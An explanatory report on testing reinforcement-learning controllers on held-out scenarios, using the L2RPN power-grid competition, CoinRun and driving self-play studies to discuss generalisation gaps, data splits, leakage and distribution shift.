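# Overfitting and distribution shift in reinforcement-learning controllers: testing policies on held-out scenarios

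## Background on controllers, scenarios and survival

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Engineers use it to build controllers for robots, vehicles, games and industrial systems. Most of the learning takes place in a simulator, since trial and error on real equipment would be slow and often dangerous. A controller trained this way can do very well in the simulated situations it trained on but fail in others, and its training results alone don't reveal this.

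The main example below is Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE launched in 2019. Entrants submit a program, and the organisers run it on a simulated electricity grid. In the competition held with the NeurIPS conference in 2020, the program had to keep the grid supplied for a week at a time, and the organisers recorded how long it lasted in each test week. The grid is a good example because it is clear at every step whether the supply has failed.

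### How a controller learns

At each discrete time step, the system is in some state, which includes everything about it that affects what happens next. The controller receives an observation of all or part of the state and chooses an action. The simulator then computes the next state and returns a reward. An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state until time runs out or something fails.

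The policy, written π, is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In the notation of van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the grid work, π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Learning means searching for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode:

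$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, an introduction for newcomers to the competitions, Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) apply these terms to the grid. The state includes demand, generation, the connections between lines and the time. The actions reconfigure the network or change what power plants produce. L2RPN controllers can observe the grid's full current state, but future demand, production and line failures are uncertain, so operating the grid well depends largely on leaving it ready for what may happen.

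Competition entrants may design their own training reward, so it need not match the competition score. The 2020 winners, from Baidu, simply rewarded survival time. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) describes a leading team in the first competition whose reward heavily penalized overloaded lines, because the official score was flat once a line was overloaded and so gave no signal to learn from. A comparison between training and test performance therefore has to use the same measure for both.

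The policy is also seldom the whole controller. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' retrospective on the 2020 competition, reports that all the top ten teams on both tracks ran simulations online before acting. They also used hand-written rules, such as doing nothing while no line is close to its limit. Testing such an entry means testing the policy, the rules and the simulation checks together. Below, π stands for whatever is under test.

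### Scenarios as fixed contexts

A scenario is one fixed setting of everything the controller does not choose. Researchers formalise scenarios with the contextual Markov decision process, a family of related control problems indexed by a context c. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a context that is drawn at the start of an episode and stays fixed until the end. The context might be the number a video game uses to generate a level or, in robotics, the friction of the floor.

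For the grid, c consists mainly of time series that the organisers call chronics, which give production, consumption and planned maintenance at each step. Marot and colleagues separate these injections of power, which the controller's actions do not influence, from the grid's topology (the pattern of connections), which they do. The injections are part of the scenario, while changes to the topology are part of the controller's behaviour. The 2020 robustness track makes this distinction slightly less clear by adding an opponent, a programmed adversary that disconnects lines. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, explain that the opponent cuts one of ten lines for four hours once a day, at a random time, and is more likely to hit heavily loaded lines. Because the loading depends on what the controller has done,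 two controllers in the same scenario can face different attacks even though the opponent's rule is fixed.

Let J(π, c) be the expected performance of π in scenario c:

$$J(\pi, c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t \;\middle|\; \pi, c\right]$$

The expectation averages over the randomness that remains once c is fixed, such as the timing of attacks or the policy's random choices. Survival time or the competition score can replace the summed reward.

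The generalisation gap is the average performance on training scenarios minus the average on held-out ones, the scenarios kept out of training. With n training scenarios $c_i$ and m held-out scenarios $c'_j$,

$$G(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, c_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} J(\pi, c'_j)$$

Definitions of the generalization gap vary. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, uses the absolute difference in performance between a source task and a target task. The signed difference is better for testing because a negative gap usually means that the held-out scenarios were easier.

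A small gap between training and test performance does not prove that a model is good. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a model performing at chance on both sets has a gap of zero. They recommend reporting the gap alongside test performance, never in its place. They also warn that when the two sets come from different distributions, one may be easier than the other. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) distinguishes the distribution of training contexts, $p_{\text{train}}(c)$, from the distribution of test contexts, $p_{\text{eval}}(c)$. How to interpret a gap depends on whether these two distributions are the same.

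### The power-grid task, step by step

Current heats a power line in proportion to the square of the current. A hot line expands and sags, and if it sags far enough, electricity can jump to the ground or a tree. Kelly and colleagues attribute the 2003 blackout in North America to this. Each line therefore has a thermal limit, and protective equipment disconnects a line that exceeds it for too long.

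Disconnecting a line protects it but endangers the rest of the grid, because the same power still has to reach consumers and shifts to the remaining lines according to their resistance. Suppose two identical parallel lines each have a limit of 100 megawatts and carry 70. If one fails, the other must carry 140. Unless someone reduces its load, it will disconnect too, and its power will shift to lines further away. This is a cascading failure, and it can end in a blackout.

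L2RPN turns this into a game with a clock. Each step lasts five minutes, which makes 288 steps a day and 2,016 a week. At every step the same things happen:

1. The controller receives the flows on all lines, the production and demand at each point, and the current connections.
2. It chooses an action or does nothing. It may first simulate a candidate action against a forecast of the next step.
3. The simulator, an open-source package called Grid2Op, applies the action if it is legal, moves demand and production to their next values and computes the new flows.
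4. Lines that have been overloaded for too long disconnect, and the simulator checks whether the grid still holds together.

*L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), the competition's page on CodaLab, gives the rules on overloads. A line above its limit can stay in service for two steps according to the page's text, or three according to its list of parameters, so the controller has ten or fifteen minutes to react. A line above 200% of its limit disconnects at once. The run ends when some consumers lose power, when power plants disconnect from the grid or when the grid splits into islands. If several lines are already out and the others are heavily loaded, the grid can collapse within a single step.

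The controller has two broad kinds of remedy. Topology changes switch a line in or out, or split a substation so that power takes a different path. They cost almost nothing, since the operator owns the equipment. Production changes, known as redispatching, order one plant to generate more and another to generate less, and the operator must pay both. The 2020 task offered more than 70,000 discrete topology actions and a 40-dimensional space of production changes. Both kinds of action are limited. The controller may alter one substation and one line per step and must then leave each alone for three steps, so a hasty action can rule out another that it needs ten minutes later. A line that has tripped on overload stays out for twelve steps, which is an hour.

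### How the competition scores a run

The organisers first calculate a monetary cost. While the grid is running, this covers the energy lost as heat in the lines plus twice the market price of any redispatched energy, because two producers must be paid. After a blackout, each remaining step adds the price of all unserved demand, marked up by a further factor. Unserved demand is far larger than losses or redispatching, so the total depends mainly on whether the controller avoids a blackout.

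They then rescale the cost to a score for each scenario, using four fixed points.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −100 | Blackout at the very start |
| 0 | Same cost as the do-nothing baseline, a controller that never acts |
| 80 | Scenario completed at a reference operating cost |
| 100 | Scenario completed with energy losses cut by a further 20% |

The score is linear between these points, and the leaderboard shows the average over 24 test weeks. In an invented example with constant demand, suppose an immediate blackout costs 1,000 units and a completed week costs 50. Doing nothing leads to a blackout about 42% of the way through the week and costs 600. A controller that lasts about 71% of the week costs 325, so its score is 80 × (600 − 325) / (600 − 50) = 40. When the do-nothing baseline fails, the score is therefore roughly proportional to how long the controller survives past the point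 where an unattended grid would have collapsed.

The rescaling can turn a small difference in survival time into a large difference in score, which affects comparisons of averages. If doing nothing would have lasted 20 steps and the controller lasts 16, the controller scores about −20, a fifth of the way from 0 to −100, for failing twenty minutes earlier. The organisers conceded in their retrospective that the scale was sometimes too harsh around zero in this way.

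An agent can survive an entire scenario and still score zero. In *0 Score Issue*, a competitor, djmax008 (2020), asked on the competition forum why this had happened. The organiser replied that doing nothing also survived that scenario, and the agent had not reduced the losses. In weeks that doing nothing survives, the scoring code in Grid2Op drops the 80-point mark and scores from 0 to 100 on operating cost alone. A controller that completes every week at the reference cost would average 80 on a test set where doing nothing always fails. If doing nothing survived a quarter of the weeks and the controller only matched its cost there, the average would fall to 60, even though the controller had no blackouts. A tester should therefore keep the survival time for each scenario, as a survival table does, as well as the mean score.

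The code obtains the 80-point mark by running a simple line-reconnecting agent with overload disconnections switched off. That run gives a sensible operating cost for a completed week, but it does not show that any controller could complete the week under the real rules.

### Three reasons for a lower test score

**Overfitting** means doing better on the scenarios used for training or selection than on new ones from the same distribution. The policy relies on behavior that happened to work in those scenarios, such as a sequence of switches that suits one winter week. Measuring overfitting requires new scenarios from the same process, and enough of them to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference.

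**Distribution shift** is a difference between the processes that produced the training and test scenarios. Examples include more wind power, a different season or an opponent that was absent in training. A policy may still perform well under such a shift. It is brittle if its performance falls sharply under a change that a competent controller could handle.

**Difficulty** affects every controller. A more heavily loaded grid has fewer ways to reroute power, so even an excellent controller will fail in more weeks. Distribution shifts often make the task harder too. When Omnes and colleagues ran the same agents with and without the opponent, they expected the added difficulty alone to lower scores somewhat.

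The choice of test scenarios can also make a test harder, even with no change in the weather or the grid. In *Learning to Run a Power Network in a sustainable world*, Marot (2020) describes a deliberate mix of ten scenarios for the 2019 competition: two that a do-nothing policy could complete, six that it could not complete but the organisers' other baselines could, and two that their expert baselines could not solve. The 2020 organisers likewise picked their 24 weeks by hand to cover different levels of difficulty. The gap between a policy's average score on ordinary training weeks and its average on such a selection is a poor measure of overfitting, because the averages would differ even for a policy that had memorised nothing. In L2RPN, the sound comparison is between the validation weeks, on which entrants received repeated feedback, and the final test weeks, because the organisers chose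 both sets by the same method.

### Dividing a score drop

A hypothetical example shows how much we can infer from scores alone. A policy averages 80 on its training scenarios, 70 on new scenarios from the same source, and 40 on scenarios from a shifted source.

The drop from 80 to 70 is the generalisation gap. Both sets of scenarios come from the same process, so with enough scenarios neither is harder on average, and the 10-point difference measures overfitting. The three averages can't distinguish between two explanations for the further 30-point drop from 70 to 40. The policy may have failed in conditions that a better one would have managed, or the shifted scenarios may have lowered any controller's score by 30 points.

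A tester can separate them with a second controller. Suppose a strong reference controller also averages 70 on the new scenarios from the original source. The tester runs it on the same shifted scenarios and uses its score there to work out how large each one is.

| Reference score on shifted scenarios | Points due to difficulty | Points due to brittleness |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 30 |
| 60 | 10 | 20 |
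| 40 | 30 | 0 |

If the reference starts from some other score, the tester compares the drops. Write $\bar J_{\text{same}}$ and $\bar J_{\text{shift}}$ for a controller's average on new scenarios from the original source and on the shifted ones. Then

$$\text{difficulty} = \bar J_{\text{same}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \bar J_{\text{shift}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$$\text{brittleness} = \left[\bar J_{\text{same}}(\pi) - \bar J_{\text{shift}}(\pi)\right] - \text{difficulty}$$

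This is simple arithmetic, and it assumes that added difficulty would lower both controllers' scores by about the same number of points. That assumption is reasonable when the controllers start from similar scores, but poor when one is already near the bottom of the scale.

The reference has to be strong. The do-nothing baseline is always available and easy to run, but on the L2RPN scale it scores 0 in every scenario by construction. Its drop is therefore always zero, and the formula would attribute all 30 points to the policy. The baseline's raw survival times are more useful because they show how soon an unattended grid collapses, but they are weak evidence of whether a skilled controller could have saved it.

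The 2019 organisers built something much stronger, which they called an oracle. They ran each test scenario under thousands of fixed topologies in parallel and recorded the reward of each one at each step. They then searched for the best-scoring path through them that used only permitted changes. Marot and colleagues used the result to put agents on a new scale:

$$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{do-nothing}}{\text{oracle} - \text{do-nothing}}$$

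with the scores multiplied by 100. This scale measured how well agents kept spare capacity on the lines, leaving survival aside. In one scenario an expert system scored −10.5, worse than doing nothing, while a learning agent scored 90.2. Difficulty cannot excuse the expert system there, because most of the possible gain was within another controller's reach. In a different scenario the same two agents scored 48 and 47. Without the oracle that might have passed for the best anyone could do, and with it the organisers could see that both had missed more than half of the available improvement.

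An oracle is given the future of each scenario, which no real controller has. If a shift makes demand or wind less predictable, every real controller performs worse but the oracle is unaffected, so the drop in the oracle's performance understates how much harder the scenarios have become. A fairer reference is a controller that receives the same observations as the policy under test and is trained on scenarios from the shifted source, excluding the test scenarios.

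A reference controller can show that a scenario is survivable by surviving it, but even a good one can't show that a scenario is impossible by failing, because it may share the policy's weakness. The L2RPN organisers met this problem in 2020 with nine weeks of the robustness track that no agent completed. Marot and colleagues later reviewed these weeks and thought that some looked tough but feasible with topology changes alone, while others would have needed redispatching as well. The rest looked nearly impossible without measures that the rules did not offer, such as cutting off some of the demand.

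## Dividing scenarios into training, validation and test sets

Measuring a generalisation gap requires scenarios that the policy has never trained on. Researchers in most branches of machine learning routinely set such data aside, but for years those in reinforcement learning trained an agent on a game or simulated robot and reported its score on the same game or robot.

### Why researchers scored agents on their training environments

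Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the habit of testing agents on their training scenarios to the field's formal problem statement, in which an agent collects reward as it goes along and there is no separate testing stage. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that, in practice, it was hard enough to get an agent to solve its training task at all.

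Researchers knew that a program could score well on a fixed game by memorizing a sequence of actions. In the Atari video games that long served as the standard benchmark, the same button presses always led to the same result. An algorithm called Brute searched for a high-scoring sequence of presses without using the screen images, and it beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. The usual remedy was to add randomness during evaluation. With "sticky actions", for example, the simulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. Random starts vary where the agent begins.

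Sticky actions and random starts defeat Brute, but they don't expose overfitting in a neural network. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on only ten mazes, then added sticky actions, random starts or both in those same mazes. The agents still scored highly, even though they did badly in new mazes.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) showed that good performance on a fixed sequence of levels can be misleading. It introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates the levels. In one experiment, every episode started at the same first level and moved on to the next whenever the agent succeeded, much as in an Atari game. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing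 about levels in general.

Splitting the scenarios can also change which methods look best. Zhao and colleagues trained seven variants of PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used training algorithm) on five simulated control tasks, with 12 training seeds for each setting and 20 test runs for each condition. The test runs added noise or altered the physics, so they measured robustness to distribution shift as well as overfitting. In 18 of the 20 combinations of task and disturbance, variants with higher training return tended to be less robust in testing. Each correlation uses only seven points, and only three of the 20 pass a conventional significance test, so this is weak evidence for a general trade-off, but it is still a good reason not to choose an algorithm by its training score.

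### Making the split

The learning algorithm uses the training set to learn a policy. The designers use the validation set to make choices, such as which reward to use or when to stop training. The tester uses the test set for the final evaluation.

Designers need a validation set, separate from the training and test sets, to choose when to stop training. Zhao and colleagues found that a simulated walking robot's training and test performance improved together at first, before the policy began to overfit. Designers can't identify the best stopping point from training scores alone. If they choose the point with the best test score, that score is biased upwards, and the bias grows as they make more choices this way.

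The procedure has four steps.

1. **Choose the unit to split.** On the grid this should be at least a whole week, in a driving simulator a map or a recorded scene, and in a game a level. It should never be a time step. Demand at 10:05 is almost the same as demand at 10:00, so a random split of time steps would put near-copies in both sets. Survival also depends on a long run of decisions, which a tester can't observe in isolated steps.
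2. **Assign the units before any tuning.** Tuning covers more than the network's weights. On the larger grids, as van der Sar and colleagues report, designers often cut the list of available actions to 1% or 2% of the original. They also set a threshold of line loading below which the policy stays inactive, and published values run from 60% to 100% of the limit. If the designers work out the action list or the threshold from all the scenarios, the test weeks have already shaped the controller.
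3. **Fix the environment seeds.** For each held-out scenario, the tester writes down the seeds that control the opponent and any other randomness, and uses the same ones for every controller. Otherwise one controller may simply get easier attacks. Training seeds should vary, since the same method can produce a good policy on one run and a poor one on the next.
4. **Reserve the final set.** Nobody runs a controller on it until the design is complete, including the hand-written rules and simulation checks.

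Watching held-out scores during training does no harm as long as no decision depends on them. Zhang and colleagues added a "test worker" to their training system that repeatedly copied the latest network and played the held-out mazes, but sent nothing back to the learner. They chose their best agents by training reward, so the test curves were visible throughout but didn't affect the selection.

### How many training scenarios it takes to close the gap

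From 2018 onwards several groups trained the same kind of agent on larger and larger sets of scenarios and measured the gap each time.

In the maze experiments, an agent collected objects with positive rewards and avoided objects with negative ones, and could score at most 2.1 points. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on separate ones. In the simplest type of maze, agents with a convolutional network (a design suited to images) scored the full 2.1 in training regardless of the number of mazes. But their test scores were −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

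The researchers then made generalisation impossible. In each training maze they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half, so that nothing about an object showed whether it was worth collecting. Agents still scored at least 2.0 when trained on up to 1,000 such mazes, and about 1.2 on 10,000. They can only have done this by memorising the mazes, and their test scores were all below zero. Memorising can even make an agent perform worse than it would with no training. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that policies trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game came close to the maximum score on that level but often scored below a random policy on other levels.

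The most detailed figures come from CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. They repeated the experiment five times with newly drawn training sets, so the results don't depend on one choice of levels. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

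| Training levels | Three-layer network, training | Three-layer network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks have a gap of about 33 points between training and test performance. With 4,000 levels, the gap is 12 points for the three-layer network and 2 for the deeper one. The number of scenarios needed therefore depends on the learner as well as the task.

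The number of training levels needed also varies widely between tasks. In a maze game from the same study, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 levels, and closing it took between 64,000 and 128,000. Across the 16 Procgen games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels. Because such experiments take a lot of computation, the Procgen team recommended a standard test with 500 training levels. They chose 500 because generalisation begins near that point, although agents still overfit heavily in most of the games. That number suits a benchmark for comparing algorithms, but it is not a suitable target for a team that wants a reliable controller.

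As the training set grows, the average training score can fall before it rises, even while the test score keeps improving. In a harder version of CoinRun, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The test score rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.9. Cobbe and colleagues think a large set acts as a curriculum, because its easier levels teach skills that help with the harder ones. A lower training score after adding scenarios is therefore no reason to return to the smaller set.

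Simple physical control tasks need far fewer scenarios. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) used random seeds to set the starting state or goal position. They trained on 1 to 100 seeds and tested on 100 others.

| Task | What the policy observes | Training seeds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | Four numbers | No overfitting seen |
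| Cartpole | Screen images | Clear overfitting with few seeds |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) | Six numbers or images | About 10 |
| Thrower (throwing a ball into a box) | 23 numbers | About 5 |
| Thrower with five boxes, one of them correct | As above, plus the correct box | More than 100 |

The two Cartpole rows describe the same physics, but only the images led to overfitting. An image contains many details that can identify a particular training run but provide no useful information about the pole. The last two rows show the effect of adding variety to the task. Five seeds were enough with one box, but a gap remained even at 100 seeds with five randomly placed boxes.

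### Where the gap stands in 2025 and 2026

Faster simulators have made very large training sets practical, and in driving the gap between training and test performance has almost disappeared. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used nine-second traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. One policy controlled every vehicle in a scene, and each vehicle had to reach its goal without hitting anything or leaving the road. The researchers trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 scenes and tested on 10,000 others. They found no significant gap when the training set had 10,000 or more scenes.

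| | Training scenes | Held-out scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles reaching their goal | 99.84% | 99.81% |
| Vehicles colliding | 0.38% | 0.44% |
| Vehicles leaving the road | 0.26% | 0.31% |

The difference in collisions is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Training took a day on a single graphics processor.

In a follow-up study, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) varied the number of training scenes from 10 to 50,000 and found that collision rates fell as they added scenes. They also used recordings of human driving to steer the policy towards normal road manners, and much less of this data was enough to make a difference. With 30 minutes of recordings, vehicles collided in 0.2% of cases on 10,000 held-out scenes, against 1.0% with none. A policy seems to need many different starting situations,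 and a simulator can supply the experience within each one. The researchers caution that Waymo's scenes may be so alike that a method looks more data-efficient than it is.

These results apply to new scenes with familiar traffic. When *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) switched the surrounding vehicles to a different traffic model, collision rates were ten times higher, and longer training did not steadily reduce them.

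A grid operator can't work out from these figures how many weeks to collect, but can find out by repeating the experiment on a small scale. The operator would train policies on 50, 100, 200 and 400 weeks, with the same number of steps each time, and score them all on the same validation weeks. If the validation score is still rising at 400 weeks, more weeks will probably help. If it has levelled off and the gap is small, the remaining failures have some other cause.

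### Leakage between the sets

Leakage occurs when the held-out set repeats information from the training set. A policy can then score well on the held-out set by memorizing the training data, so the measured gap between training and held-out performance is too small. Control data is prone to leakage because it consists of long time series, and segments of the same series resemble each other.

Neighbouring weeks are the simplest case of overlap between training and test sets. Suppose a cold spell lasts from Thursday to the following Wednesday, and a major line is out for repair throughout. If the first week goes into the training set and the second into the test set, the policy is tested on much the same demand as it was trained on, with the same line missing. Splitting by month reduces the problem, and leaving out a week at each boundary reduces it further.

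Shared weather years are harder to spot. If a generator produces 200 scenarios by combining five historical years of wind and sunshine with random variations in demand, two scenarios can have different names and different demand but exactly the same wind. A random split would put every weather year in all three sets, so the test would not measure how the policy performs in a new year. Splitting by weather year fixes this, but it leaves five independent units where there seemed to be 200, and a single test year may be unusually mild or stormy.

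**Shifting the start time** creates more scenarios but adds little information. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) uses 18 training weeks for a small simulated grid. It cuts five three-day episodes from each week, one starting on each of the first five days, and counts them as 90 training environments. These episodes total 270 days but cover only 126 different days, because episodes that start a day apart share two of their three days.

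This is a sensible way to vary training, and it caused no leakage here because the researchers had set aside whole weeks for testing. Cutting the episodes first and splitting them afterwards would have been a serious mistake. If a tester drew 18 of the 90 episodes at random as a test set, about 98% of the test episodes would share at least one day with a training episode.

The same rule applies when weeks are split into single days. Van der Sar and colleagues describe two recent grid agents whose designers split the scenarios this way, partly to get more usable data from weeks in which an agent fails early. Anyone who does this should assign the weeks to sets before splitting them, so that days from the same week stay in the same set. The test should still use whole weeks if the controller will have to run for that long, because restarting every midnight removes any problems that the controller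 has accumulated.

Changing the random seed can make a scenario look new when little has changed. In the maze experiments, random starts moved the agent to another square but left the walls and rewards in place, so agents that had memorised ten mazes passed this check. On the grid, rerunning a training week with a new environment seed changes only the opponent's attacks. Such a run can test how well the policy copes with different attacks, but the week still belongs to the training set.

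Even when each seed generates a whole scenario, it is safer to compare the training and test scenarios themselves than to compare their seed numbers. CoinRun has about 4.3 billion possible level seeds, and the agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels saw about two million of them, so a given test seed had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing in training. But different seeds can produce the same scenario when few scenarios are possible. The maze game in that study included mazes as small as three squares across, which can't have many layouts.

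A tester can check for leakage by finding the training week with the most similar demand and wind for each held-out week, then testing whether the policy survives longer in weeks that have a close match. If it does, the policy may be relying on memory of the training weeks. Unusual weeks may also be harder, so the tester should run the same weeks with a reference controller trained on other data.

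### Two ways of splitting grid scenarios

Before training, van der Sar and colleagues divided the scenarios for a 14-substation grid into 80% for training, 10% for testing and 10% for validation. They then compared the finished agents on the validation scenarios. They used "test" and "validation" the opposite way from this report, where the test set is the one used for the final comparison. The driving studies' held-out scenes likewise come from the part of Waymo's data labelled "validation". Because the labels vary, it is safer to identify a set by how the researchers used it.

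If the assignment is random, a split like this can support a claim about average performance on new scenarios from the same source. It can also support a comparison between agents, because they all face the same held-out scenarios. In the survey, each learning agent was trained with five seeds and the results were averaged, so one lucky run is less likely to decide the comparison. The number of scenarios in each set matters more than the percentage, since a tenth could mean 100 scenarios out of 1,000 or only five out of 50.

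The survey also illustrates how easily a test set can turn into a validation set. It compared many design choices and combined the best findings in a single "Rainbow" agent. If results on the test scenarios guided that combination, the agent's score on them is likely to be somewhat too high. An unbiased score would require scenarios that played no part in the earlier comparisons.

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues had only 20 weeks of data for a five-substation grid, and they held two out of training. They chose weeks 17 and 19 because an earlier study had identified both as very difficult for the do-nothing baseline. They evaluated their agents on all 20 weeks throughout training. Agents with their best design reliably completed both held-out weeks after about 100,000 training steps, roughly as soon as they did most of the training weeks.

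This is good evidence that the agents could handle two difficult weeks they had not trained on, since an agent that had only memorised its training weeks would probably have failed. But two weeks are very little evidence of how often the agents would fail in general. A controller that fails in half of all such weeks has a 25% chance of surviving both, and one that fails in a fifth of them has a 64% chance.

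Two weeks picked for their difficulty cannot give a fair estimate of the generalisation gap. The researchers compared their designs on all 20 weeks, so none remained for a final test of the best one.

With so few scenarios, cross-validation would make better use of them. The tester divides the 20 weeks at random into ten pairs and trains ten times, leaving out a different pair each time. Each week is then held out once, which gives 20 results instead of two. This takes ten times as much training, and the results measure the training method rather than any one finished policy. The designers must also make their choices before cross-validation begins, or make them again in each round using only the 18 remaining weeks.

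## Choosing how the test scenarios differ from the training ones

Testing on a random split of the scenarios can reveal overfitting, but it doesn't show how the controller performs when conditions change. Next year's grid may have new wind farms, different weather and a line out of service that was always available in training. To learn how such changes affect the controller, testers have to build them into the test scenarios and choose which ones to include, since no test can cover them all.

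### What can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify changes by where they enter the control loop. They write one step of the loop as a joint probability of the state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r, and split it into factors:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

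Five components can shift between training and test: the initial-state distribution, the observation mechanism, the policy implementation, the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism. The initial-state distribution applies only at the start of an episode, since the transition dynamics determine every later state. The examples below are illustrative.

| What changes | On the grid | On a robot | Component |
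|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Several lines are already overloaded when the week begins | The robot starts in an unfamiliar pose | Initial-state distribution |
| External inputs | Demand rises, or wind replaces gas | Gusts of wind push the robot | Transition dynamics |
| System dynamics | A line has a lower thermal limit | The torso is longer | Transition dynamics |
| Observations | A meter reports line flows one step late | Joint sensors are noisy | Observation mechanism |
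| Execution of actions | A circuit breaker fails to open | Motors add random error to each command | Transition dynamics |
| The policy's computation | Cheaper hardware rounds the network's outputs | The same | Policy implementation |
| Reward | The price of redispatching doubles | Energy use costs more | Reward mechanism |

Some of these assignments are conventions. Wibowo and colleagues treat conditions that stay fixed for a whole episode, such as a road layout, as part of the initial state, and conditions that change during it as part of the dynamics. Grid demand is part of the dynamics under that rule because it changes every five minutes, even though the competition organisers fix the whole series in advance.

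Faulty execution is another borderline case. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of more than 60 control tasks that separates disruptions to the agent's observations, to its actions on the way to the simulator, and to the simulated environment. Wibowo and colleagues instead treat noise added after the policy has chosen an action as a change in dynamics, and reserve "policy implementation" for changes in how the hardware or software computes the choice. Either scheme works if the tester records exactly what changed.

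A policy normally doesn't receive the reward after training, so changing the reward for a test alters the policy's score but not its actions. The test shows whether the same behaviour still scores well under the new reward.

The taxonomy defines a shift as a change in the process that generates the data, and such a change may not be visible in the data itself. Suppose an agent starts on the left of a room 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Then the share of starts on the left falls to 30%, and someone mirrors the camera image. The camera still shows the agent on the left 70% of the time, although two components of the process have changed. A tester who compares only the controller's inputs in training and testing could miss both changes.

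### Rankings depend on which component changes

Wibowo and colleagues tested the five components one at a time in a Gridworld, a 30 × 30 board on which an agent moves one cell per step, avoids ten obstacles and tries to reach a goal. The agent sees only the cells around it. They trained three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) for 400 episodes, changing one component after episode 250, and ran each combination five times.

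For the starting state, they moved the agent from the bottom edge of the board to the right edge. For the dynamics, they made the obstacles move one cell at every step. For observations, they shifted the agent's view by one cell along both axes. For policy implementation, they rounded the network's outputs before it chose an action. For reward, they cut the goal reward and the collision penalty from 10 points to 1 and raised the penalty for each move from 0.0001 to 0.1.

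The table gives the average success rate over the 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it.

| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| New starting position | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| Moving obstacles | 80% | 59% | 46% |
| Displaced view | 44% | 56% | 76% |
| Rounded outputs | 87% | 82% | 81% |
| New rewards | 75% | 63% | 68% |

DQN did best and PPO worst with moving obstacles, but the order reversed with a displaced view. A tester who tried only one of these changes would have recommended the wrong algorithm for the other.

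The ranking can also depend on the measure. The researchers combined average success after the change, success at the end and speed of recovery into one adaptation score. DQN had the highest average success with rounded outputs, but PPO had the highest adaptation score because it recovered sooner and had higher success at the end.

Several of the differences between algorithms are small compared with the variation between runs. Each success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, which smooths out the initial drop because a single failure can lower the average by at most two percentage points. The agents also kept learning, so the experiment mostly measures recovery, whereas a grid controller usually runs under new conditions with a fixed policy.

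The ranking of fixed policies can also change with the type of shift tested. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed scores from RL-ViGen, a benchmark in which agents that control robots or cars from camera images face visual changes they did not train on. On tasks with a robot hand, two methods called SGQN and PIE-G both succeeded nearly 90% of the time under training conditions. Under severe changes to the scene's colours, PIE-G did better, succeeding 60% of the time compared with 32% for SGQN. Under severe camera movement, SGQN did better, succeeding 51% of the time compared with 16% for PIE-G.

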